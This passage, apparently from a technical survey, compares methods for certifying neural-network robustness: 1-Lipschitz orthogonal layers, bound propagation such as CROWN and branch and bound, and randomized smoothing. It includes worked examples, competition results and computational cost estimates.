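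A fixed time budget avoids training to convergence, which is impractical because the loss of these networks falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs. It also reflects practice, since developers pay for hours of training. But it makes the results depend on the quality of the code and on the GPU, and the ranking changes with the budget. After two hours, CPL-M led SOC-M by 61.6% to 60.3%, while after 24 hours SOC-M led by 66.3% to 65.1%. LOT-M gained four points between 10 and 24 hours and was probably still improving. According to the technical appendix, all these layers have similar expressive power and could reach comparable accuracy if trained to convergence.

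A more serious limitation is that the benchmark used a single architecture, which has no skip connections. These add a layer's input to its output and are standard in modern networks. Leaving them out favours layers that can already pass their input through. Prach and colleagues also did not vary depth, batch size or the optimizer, and used only simple changes to the training images, such as random crops and flips.

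Later results suggest that these choices matter a great deal. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same layers in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, with additional training images from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 78.2% for SOC, 77.7% for Cayley, 76.8% for SLL and 76.4% for LOT, as reprinted in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). These results are 1.8 points apart, compared with 5.2 points for the best networks with the same four layers in the benchmark, and Cayley has moved from last place to second. All four gained at least 11 points, far more than the possible gain from switching layers in the benchmark. So the benchmark's measurements of speed and memory are a better guide than its accuracy ranking.

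### Newer ways to get an ordinary convolution

AOL, BCOP and two later methods add no computation to a prediction because they produce an ordinary kernel. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) extends BCOP to strided convolutions, which move the kernel by more than one position at a time and so shrink the image.

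Most earlier orthogonal layers imitate a stride by rearranging the image so that it has fewer positions and more channels. For a stride of 2, this quadruples the number of input channels. The computation needed to make a matrix orthogonal grows with the cube of the number of channels, so it can increase by a factor of 64. Boissin and colleagues instead start with a kernel whose size equals the stride, so the patches do not overlap and each input value belongs to exactly one patch. Making the reshaped kernel orthogonal then makes the whole convolution orthogonal. They merge this kernel with a BCOP kernel to get other sizes. For example, two 2 × 2 kernels combine into one 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2.

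Boissin and colleagues report that training on ImageNet with their method, AOC, took only 10% longer than training an unconstrained network. BCOP was much slower in the benchmark, where it completed less than a sixth as many epochs as AOL at the smallest size. Part of the difference comes from the task. Preparing a kernel takes the same work for any image size, so it is a smaller share of the computation on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 49 times as many positions as a CIFAR image. The slowdown that Prach and colleagues measured therefore applies mainly to small images and to older code.

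*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also produces an ordinary kernel, but by a different method. It bounds each layer with a matrix inequality like the one in LipSDP and constructs the kernel to satisfy that inequality automatically, so training needs no semidefinite solver. Training does require matrix inverses, but they aren't needed afterward.

Pauli and colleagues timed single layers with random weights on a notebook computer. LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, depending on the number of channels and the image size. Cayley and Sandwich layers, which both use the Fourier transform, took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds. Pauli and colleagues point out that this difference could determine whether a robot's control loop can run 100 times a second or only once every ten seconds.

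Caching probably explains why this gap of two to three orders of magnitude didn't appear in the benchmark, where Cayley was about as fast as CPL. Pauli and colleagues describe Sandwich layers as computing inverses at prediction time, and the original Cayley code does the same. In the example layer with 128 channels, leaving out the cache multiplies the work on a single image by 129. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Fourier layers must be hundreds of times slower. Ordinary kernels still have an advantage because they need no large cache and work with the convolution routines that devices already have.

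The evidence on accuracy is limited to small networks that classify handwritten digits. With a Lipschitz bound of 1, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 95.6% for LipKernel, 92.9% for Cayley and 96.3% for Sandwich. Prach and colleagues left Sandwich out of their main comparison because its gradients almost vanished in the early layers of their much deeper network. A digit classifier with two convolutions is too shallow to test whether LipKernel would avoid this problem.

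### Making Fourier layers cheaper to train

Lai and colleagues kept the Fourier transform but reduced the computation at each frequency. Their layer, BRO, computes W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a matrix with fewer columns than rows. Multiplying a vector by W reverses the part that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns the point (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which is equally far from the origin.

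The layer only has to invert VᵀV, a square matrix with as many rows as V has columns. If V is 128 × 32, VᵀV is 32 × 32, and inverting it takes about a sixty-fourth of the computation needed for a 128 × 128 matrix. The formula is also exact, whereas LOT needs ten Newton steps and must store them all during training. Lai and colleagues report substantially lower training time and memory use than LOT, and faster predictions than SOC, which has to repeat its convolutions.

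A single BRO layer reverses some directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't represent every orthogonal matrix. It can't produce a quarter turn, for example. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks with BRO layers were still competitive with LOT and SOC networks. In the results with generated images, BRO reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2% for SOC. BRO therefore weakens the benchmark's conclusion that Fourier layers are too slow and use too much memory for large networks, although the number of matrices per layer still grows with the number of image positions.

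### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt removes that dependence on image size. Older orthogonal layers rebuild their matrices from unconstrained parameters for every batch. Hu and colleagues instead store the orthogonal matrix itself and update it by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential is a slight rotation, so the product stays orthogonal.

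Hu and colleagues approximate the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series, because computing it exactly at every step would take too long. A few terms are enough because large networks train with small learning rates, which keep each rotation small. For steps smaller than 0.05, they stop after the squared term, and the first term they leave out is at most about 0.00002. They use more terms for larger steps. An update adds at most five matrix multiplications, or about 10 million multiply-accumulates with 128 channels, compared with 537 million for Cayley and 21 billion for LOT in the example layer.

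The small errors add up over thousands of steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This takes a lot of computation but happens only at the end of each epoch. In a test on CIFAR-10, leaving it out reduced certified accuracy from 73.2% to 72.3%.

Hu and colleagues also replaced the convolutions. In each block, an orthogonal matrix first mixes the channels at every position. A quarter of the channels then shift by one position, split equally between up, down, left and right, and further orthogonal matrices mix the channels again. The shifts bring information from neighbouring positions without any multiplication. Without them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels also reduced it, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

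They justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. When the kernel is much smaller than the image, this follows from the fact that a distance-preserving layer must map two images, each with one bright pixel in a different place, to outputs at right angles to each other. If the kernel had several non-zero weights, one could place the two pixels so that their outputs overlapped at exactly one position. The product there would not be zero, so the outputs would not be at right angles.

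The training speeds come from ImageNet runs on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. A LipNeXt network with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch, and one with two billion took 17.8 minutes (converted from a run on two machines). BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LiResNet, which estimates layer norms by power iteration, took 5.3 minutes with 51 million. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt is about twelve times the size of BRONet but took 15% less time per epoch.

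Some of this advantage comes from the number format. LipNeXt trains with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that modern GPUs process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, so Hu and colleagues ran it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transform needs complex numbers, which take up twice the space and can't make full use of the fast hardware. LipNeXt's advantage on current GPUs therefore doesn't mean that it does proportionally less arithmetic.

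LipNeXt casts doubt on the benchmark's finding that the M networks usually do best. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped only up to 64 layers. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy eventually fell as the network grew, unless they added generated images. The best size therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the training time. These experiments did not fix the number of training hours, so they don't show which layer a team with one GPU and one day should choose. The newer comparison with generated images also leaves out CPL, so it doesn't test whether CPL is still the best all-round choice.

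Hu and colleagues report training speeds for LipNeXt but no prediction times. Once the program has merged adjacent matrices, a block needs two matrix multiplications per image position, which is two-ninths of the work of a 3 × 3 convolution of the same width. But the one-billion-parameter network has 32 blocks of 4,096 channels, so it does about 1.07 billion multiply-accumulates at every position. The benchmark's M network, with standard convolutions, needs about 0.78 billion for an entire CIFAR-10 image.

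## The case for bound propagation: deterministic certificates for ordinary networks

Bound propagation needs no special layers, whereas a Lipschitz margin certificate is useful only for a network built and trained for the purpose. Given an existing network, a set of allowed inputs and a claim about the outputs, bound propagation tries to prove the claim. The proof involves no sampling, so a certificate has no failure probability, although rounding errors in the program's arithmetic can still make a certificate wrong. If the result is inconclusive, the user can try again with a tighter method that takes more computation.

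### What it can prove

The set of allowed inputs can take shapes other than a ball around one image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems from many fields. In one, a network advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, and a verification program has to prove properties of that advice over ranges of flight situations. In another, the program has to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. A third represents a sentence as 30 numbers and gives each number its own range. A Lipschitz certificate suits such problems poorly because it is a single radius that applies equally in all directions.

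Bound propagation can also handle attention, because it works only on bounded regions of inputs, where attention's slope is limited. The competition includes two vision transformers, though they have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each.

Interval bounds suit the ℓ∞ norm, because limiting the change to each coordinate gives an interval for each coordinate. They work poorly for the ℓ2 norm, because the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 lets every pixel value change by its full range, which makes useful prediction impossible. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods, therefore tests only ℓ∞ perturbations. It also claims that no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms, but this overlooks 1-Lipschitz networks.

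### Interval bounds

The simplest method describes the range of each number by a centre c and a radius r, so that the number lies between c − r and c + r. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the formulas are

new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The radius formula covers the worst case, in which every input moves as far as it can in whichever direction pushes the output the same way. To pass an interval through a ReLU, the program applies the ReLU to both ends. The new centre is half the sum of the results, and the new radius is half their difference.

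For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, each of which may change by up to 1. Its two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their centres are 3 and 1, and both radii are 2, so the first unit lies between 1 and 5 and the second between −1 and 3. After the ReLU, the second lies between 0 and 3. If the margin between two classes is the first unit's output minus the second's, plus 1, its lower bound is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the method returns "unknown".

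The prediction is in fact robust, since the margin never falls below 1. The interval calculation combines the lowest value of the first unit, which requires x₁ = 1, with the highest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 3. These values cannot occur together, but the intervals don't record which inputs each unit depends on. The resulting errors build up from layer to layer, and Mao and colleagues cite findings that they grow exponentially with depth.

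Each layer takes one multiplication by W and one by |W|. On the running example, this takes 2 × 3.01 million = 6.02 million multiply-accumulates, so the forward-pass equivalent is 2. The program can compute |W| once and store it. The two multiplications are independent, so a GPU with idle capacity can run them in parallel, and the latency may be close to that of one pass. Memory use hardly changes, because the program stores two numbers per unit instead of one.

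### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. To do this, it replaces every ReLU with two straight lines, one never above the ReLU and one never below it.

If a ReLU is always active (its input y is never negative) or always inactive (y is never positive), a single line describes it exactly. If y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is undecided, and two lines bound it from above and below. The upper line, u(y − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is ay, for any slope a between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

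To find a lower bound on the margin, the program works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this step, called back-substitution, eventually gives a linear function of the inputs. For an ℓ∞ perturbation, the lowest value of that function in the allowed region is its value at the centre minus the radius times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For an ℓ2 perturbation, the Euclidean norm of the coefficients replaces that sum, so CROWN can handle both norms.

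In the two-unit example, the first ReLU is always active, and the second is undecided, with l = −1 and u = 3. Its upper line is 0.75(y + 1). The margin is therefore at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25.

At the original input, this is 2.5. Subtracting 0.25 + 1.75 = 2 gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is enough for a certificate. Most of the effect of x₁ cancels out, which the interval calculation did not account for.

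### From 11 to 2,000 forward passes

The program needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines, and the total amount of computation depends mostly on how it gets them. CROWN-IBP, a variant from 2020, takes them from interval bounds and uses back-substitution only for the final margins. On the running example, the interval bounds for the three hidden layers take 6 million multiply-accumulates. There are nine margins, one between the top class and each other class, and each is a row of 1,000 coefficients. Carrying the nine rows back through one 1,000 × 1,000 layer takes 9 million multiply-accumulates, so all three layers take 27 million. The total is 33 million, about as much as 11 forward passes, or 12 if the program also has to make an ordinary prediction to find the top class.

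Full CROWN also uses back-substitution for the hidden layers, except the first, where the interval formula is already exact. Each of the second layer's 1,000 units needs its own row of coefficients, and carrying 1,000 rows back through one layer takes a billion multiply-accumulates. The third layer's rows go back through two layers, which takes two billion. Lower and upper bounds use different lines and so need separate coefficients, which doubles the total to six billion. Adding the 27 million for the margins and dividing by the 3.01 million in one forward pass gives the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes.

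Fast-Lin, an earlier method, uses the same slope for both lines, which makes the two sets of coefficients identical and halves the work. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer, using one CPU thread. CROWN averaged 16.7 seconds per image and Fast-Lin averaged 9.0, but CROWN's certified ℓ∞ radii were 26% larger.

The number of operations grows with the cube of the width w and the square of the number of layers l, because rows from later layers must be propagated back through more layers. (The estimate of lw³ in the survey by Li and colleagues omits one factor of l.) With ten hidden layers instead of three, full CROWN would take about as much computation as 9,000 forward passes.

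A program can avoid much of this work. If interval bounds already show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, tighter bounds on its input would not change its line. Mao and colleagues found that interval bounds left 1.3% to 3.4% of the ReLUs undecided in CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification. If 3% of each layer's units in the running example were undecided, the program would need 30 rows per layer instead of 1,000, and the total would fall to about 70 forward-pass equivalents. Networks with ordinary training have many more undecided units, so the program would save less work on them.

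### Memory, convolutions and the number of classes

Full CROWN needs much more memory than intervals. In the running example, a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 coefficients takes 4 MB, and the program needs one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. An ordinary prediction needs 4 KB for a layer's outputs. The slopes differ from image to image, so a batch of 100 images needs 100 pairs of matrices, or 800 MB. CROWN-IBP keeps nine rows per image, or 36 KB.

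Convolutions make little difference to the computation needed for interval bounds, because the program runs each convolution twice, the second time with the absolute values of the kernel. They make full CROWN take far more, because a convolutional layer has many units relative to its number of weights. The layer used above to compare 1-Lipschitz designs, with 16 × 16 positions and 128 channels, has 32,768 units. Carrying one unit's coefficients back through such a layer can take about as much computation as one ordinary pass through it, so bounding a whole layer can take tens of thousands of passes instead of 1,000.

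Back-substitution through the first few convolutions takes less work, because each unit depends only on a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below, so most coefficients are zero. But the patch grows to 5 × 5, then 7 × 7, and covers most of the image after about eight layers. A full matrix of coefficients between two layers of this size has 1.07 billion entries and takes up 4.3 GB for the lower bounds alone.

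Each rival class adds a row. If the running example had 200 classes, as Tiny ImageNet does, CROWN-IBP would carry back 199 rows and take about 190 forward-pass equivalents instead of 11. According to Mao and colleagues, the original version of CROWN-IBP could not scale to training on datasets with this many classes. A later version, loss fusion, bounds the training loss directly. The loss is a single number, so one row is enough for any number of classes.

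### Branch and bound

If even full CROWN returns "unknown", the program can use branch and bound, which picks an undecided ReLU and treats positive and negative values of its input as separate cases. In each case, that ReLU is exactly linear. If the margin's lower bound is positive in both cases, the certificate holds. Otherwise, the program splits another ReLU in each case that failed.

In the two-unit example, a single split gives the exact minimum margin. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 2x₂ + 1, which is at least 1. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit's output is zero, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is at least 2. The minimum is the smaller of these bounds, 1.

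The bound of 2 is still too low, because the margin only reaches 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where x₁ − x₂ is positive, and this case only covers inputs where it is negative. The β-CROWN technique corrects this by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin, where β is a positive number that the program sets. The added term is negative here, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the sum is 2x₁ + 1, which is at least 3, the true minimum of the margin in this case.

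Another technique, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Each step repeats the back-substitution, so the computation grows with the number of steps. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both techniques with branch and bound and uses a GPU to process many cases at once.

With unlimited time, branch and bound would settle every problem by finding either a proof or a perturbation that changes the prediction. But each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided ReLUs could produce about a million cases, and 90 (3% of the running example's hidden units) could produce about 10²⁷. Most cases end long before the program has split every ReLU, but nobody can tell in advance how long a particular input will take. Users therefore set a time limit, after which the program returns "unknown".

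Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is unusable in real-time systems for networks of any interesting size, and that even relaxation-based methods are too slow. This criticism is fair for branch and bound and for full CROWN on large networks, but not for interval bounds, which take only one more forward pass than a Lipschitz certificate.

### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every verifier on rented servers of equal cost. In 2026, most of the 13 verifiers ran on a server with an A10G, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Ladner and colleagues report time limits per problem of 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 116 seconds for aircraft turn advice and up to 480 seconds for traffic signs. Correct answers earned the same points however long they took, so these limits are only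 upper bounds on the time a solved problem took. The organisers also adjusted for each verifier's startup time, which was 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, but a company that certified images continuously would avoid repeated startups by keeping the program loaded.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. VGG-16 had only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and some allowed changes to just one pixel. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters.

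α,β-CROWN came first, with answers to 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its developers had written it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples with a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits a ReLU. It completed 544 proofs in the main track, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. On the aircraft networks, which have only 300 hidden units, it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 it proved none, compared with 127, but that comparison is less fair because the benchmark excluded every image that plain CROWN could certify and SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

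α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate counts counterexamples as well as certificates, and each benchmark's organisers choose networks and perturbation sizes that are neither too easy nor hopeless. The CIFAR-100 networks, for instance, were trained with CROWN bounds. The rate therefore does not mean that α,β-CROWN could certify 94% of images for an arbitrary classifier.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

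For image classifiers with ordinary training, bounds that are quick to compute are usually too loose to be useful. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, Zhang and colleagues report an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169, less than half a brightness level. Branch and bound does not necessarily help. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by an attack, a method called adversarial training. The network classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under a strong attack of size 2/255, but a branch-and-bound verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten. Bound propagation therefore needs special training on networks of this size, even if it needs no special layers.

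Advocates of bound propagation reply that training can make the bounds tight. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues proposed computing the training loss from the worst scores the interval bounds allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Training then adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in this worst case.

Training with bound propagation does not take much extra computation. According to Mao and colleagues, a training step takes 2 times as much computation as standard training for interval bounds and 4 times as much for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. Adversarial training with M attack steps takes M + 1 times as much as standard training. On one L4, a mid-range data-centre GPU, training a seven-layer convolutional network took 3.3 hours with interval bounds and 7.8 hours with adversarial training.

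Training with tighter bounds does not necessarily produce better networks. Researchers have tried several kinds of linear bounds and often got worse results than with intervals. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which becomes less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights when the bounds are tighter. Interval bounds, which take the least computation, have therefore turned out to be the most effective for training.

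The best recent methods rely less on interval bounds. SABR runs an attack to find a damaging perturbation, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best box was a tenth as wide as the full perturbation region used in training. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss from an attack and the loss from interval bounds, with a weight of 1% on the interval loss at this radius. Neither method computes a valid bound on the worst case during training, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier issues them afterward.

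The table gives Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The three middle columns show certified accuracy for the same network under increasingly computationally demanding verifiers, and the last column shows the total certification time for the test set.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Intervals only | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Hours to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
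| Interval bounds | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 36 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% | 53 |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 44 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 75 |

For the network trained with interval bounds, two forward passes certify 54.2% of the images. No verifier could have certified more than 56.1%, because the network misclassified the rest or an attack succeeded on them. A day and a half of further computation raised the certified share by less than two percentage points.

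The MTL-IBP network is more accurate and more robust, but its certificates take much longer to compute. Interval bounds certify almost none of the test images, and full verification took an average of 27 seconds per image. A stronger verifier could certify at most 3.3 points more, because the network classified only 67.7% of the images correctly under attack.

### What tight bounds cost in accuracy

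With standard training, the same seven-layer network classified 91.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Training with interval bounds lowered this by 24 points, and training with MTL-IBP by 12. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, to 88.7%, so some of this loss comes from making the network robust at all, and the rest comes from making its robustness provable.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task and the radius. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, standard training gave 99.5% accuracy, while interval training at a radius of 0.1 gave 98.9% and a certified accuracy of 98.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy fell to 48.5% with interval training and 54.3% with the newer MTL-IBP, but both methods had a certified accuracy of about 35%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, standard training reached 48.0% accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 36.0% and a certified accuracy of 27.7%.

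The two-unit example suggests why tight intervals reduce accuracy. Its bound was loose because x₁ raised both hidden units and the two effects largely cancelled out. A network with tight interval bounds must avoid such cancellation, which restricts the functions it can compute. Mao and colleagues measured how close interval bounds came to the best possible ones. At small radii, the networks with the loosest intervals consistently had the highest certified accuracy under branch and bound. At large radii, there was no such clear pattern, and networks needed much tighter intervals to be certifiable at all.

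More accurate networks also take longer to verify. For one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit, and those alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

Nearly half of those timeouts came from one network, a wider version of the seven-layer design for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It had higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower version (85.4% compared with 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% compared with 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wide network and 6.6% for the narrow one. If all of those images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrow one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though fewer of its images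 were certified.

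## The case for randomized smoothing: certificates for any classifier by sampling

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers or access to the network's weights. It only requires submitting images and reading the predicted classes, so the network can run on someone else's server. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) used this to give online image-recognition services what was apparently their first provable defense.

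In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a 50-layer network. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, using two publicly available models with 857 million parameters in total.

### How the procedure works

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and the program adds it to every value of the input. Nobody can compute exactly what share of all possible noisy copies a neural network would assign to each class, so Cohen and colleagues estimate these vote shares:

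1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true vote share. The chance that p is too high is at most the failure probability α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate and a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

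Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

If σ is 0.25 and 90,000 of the 100,000 votes are for cat, the lower confidence bound is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.265, or about 0.316. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound would be 0.868 and the radius 0.279, so a hundredth of the samples gives 88% of the radius.

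The second step uses new copies because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class will usually get less than half of the second vote, and the procedure abstains.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

The radius formula follows from a limit on how fast vote shares can change. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to some class, and let s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)). Cohen and colleagues cite a later proof that s has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm, whatever the base classifier. A perturbation δ can therefore lower s by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The class keeps its majority while s is positive, so the vote can't change if ‖δ‖ < σ × s(x).

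The factor 1/σ appears because the perturbation is measured in standard deviations of the noise. The noisy copies form a cloud that moves with the input, and the vote share falls fastest when the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For such a classifier, a share of 90% means that the input is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of 36/255 toward the boundary cuts that distance by 0.56 standard deviations to 0.72, and the share drops to 76%. The same perturbation cannot lower the share further for any base classifier that starts at 90%. Since this worst case is possible, no method that uses only the vote share can certify a larger radius than randomized smoothing does.

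Smoothing is therefore also a Lipschitz margin certificate, with s as the margin. The Lipschitz constant comes from the noise, so it doesn't grow with depth and the layers need no restrictions. But the network doesn't output s directly, so s has to be estimated, which is why smoothing takes so many forward passes.

When there are many classes, the standard procedure certifies a smaller radius than it could, because it assumes that all votes outside the top class could belong to one rival. The full theorem uses the runner-up's share and gives a radius of σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the top two classes. Suppose the top class has 60% of the votes and forty others have 1% each. Ignoring sampling error, the full formula gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25, while the standard procedure gives 0.06.

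### How many votes a radius takes

Even if every vote agrees, a finite sample can't prove that the true share is 100%. A class with a share of α^(1/n) would win all n votes with probability α, so α^(1/n) is the highest lower bound that n votes can support. The table gives the largest possible radius for α = 0.001.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on share | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 |
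|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Because a fixed number of votes can certify only up to a maximum radius, graphs of certified accuracy against radius fall abruptly to zero at the right-hand end.

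The same calculation can give the number of votes needed to certify a radius r chosen in advance. The true share has to be above Φ(r/σ), so the smallest sufficient number of unanimous votes is ln α / ln Φ(r/σ), rounded up. At the common test radius of 36/255 with σ = 0.25, the threshold is 71.4%, and 21 votes are enough. At radius 1 with σ = 0.5, the threshold is 97.7%, which requires 301 votes. Choosing the candidate takes another 100 copies, so these certificates take 121 and 401 forward passes in total. Full CROWN takes the equivalent of about 2,000 on the running example.

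So the 100,000 passes are a convention, and an easy input at a modest radius needs a tiny fraction of them. A stricter failure probability α has little effect on this, because the number of passes needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α and merely doubles when α goes from one in a thousand to one in a million.

The choice of σ matters far more. Certifying radius 1 with σ = 0.25 instead of 0.5 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. More noise makes large radii easier to reach, but it also obscures the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. They point out that high-resolution images, such as ImageNet's, tolerate more noise than small ones.

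Real votes are rarely unanimous, and inputs whose vote share is near the threshold need many more votes. The uncertainty in a measured share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number needed. For the 71.4% threshold, about 1,500 votes give an even chance of a certificate if the true share is 75%. That rises to about 52,000 votes at 72% and about 1.5 million at 71.5%, and no number of votes is enough if the true share is below the threshold.

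For such inputs, it can be better to use the computation for a steadier base classifier. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) averaged the outputs of several networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In one modelled example, using 50 networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies with a single network raised it by 28%.

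Some researchers already use far fewer samples. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses 10,000 for estimation on CIFAR-10. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only 200. This is reasonable because 200 unanimous votes can certify a radius of up to 1.83σ, which is about 0.46 at the paper's smallest σ of 0.25, and the largest radius it tests is 0.15.

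### Measured time and memory

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed the standard procedure on a data-centre GPU and on small devices. The table combines their results with the 2019 figures. All results are for 100,000 noisy copies of one image.

| Dataset | Base classifier | Hardware | Seconds per certificate | Source |
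|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | RTX 2080 Ti | 15 | Cohen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | A100 | 9.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | Jetson Orin Nano | 91.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | Raspberry Pi 4 | 690.9 | Lin and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | A100 | 123.5 | Lin and colleagues |

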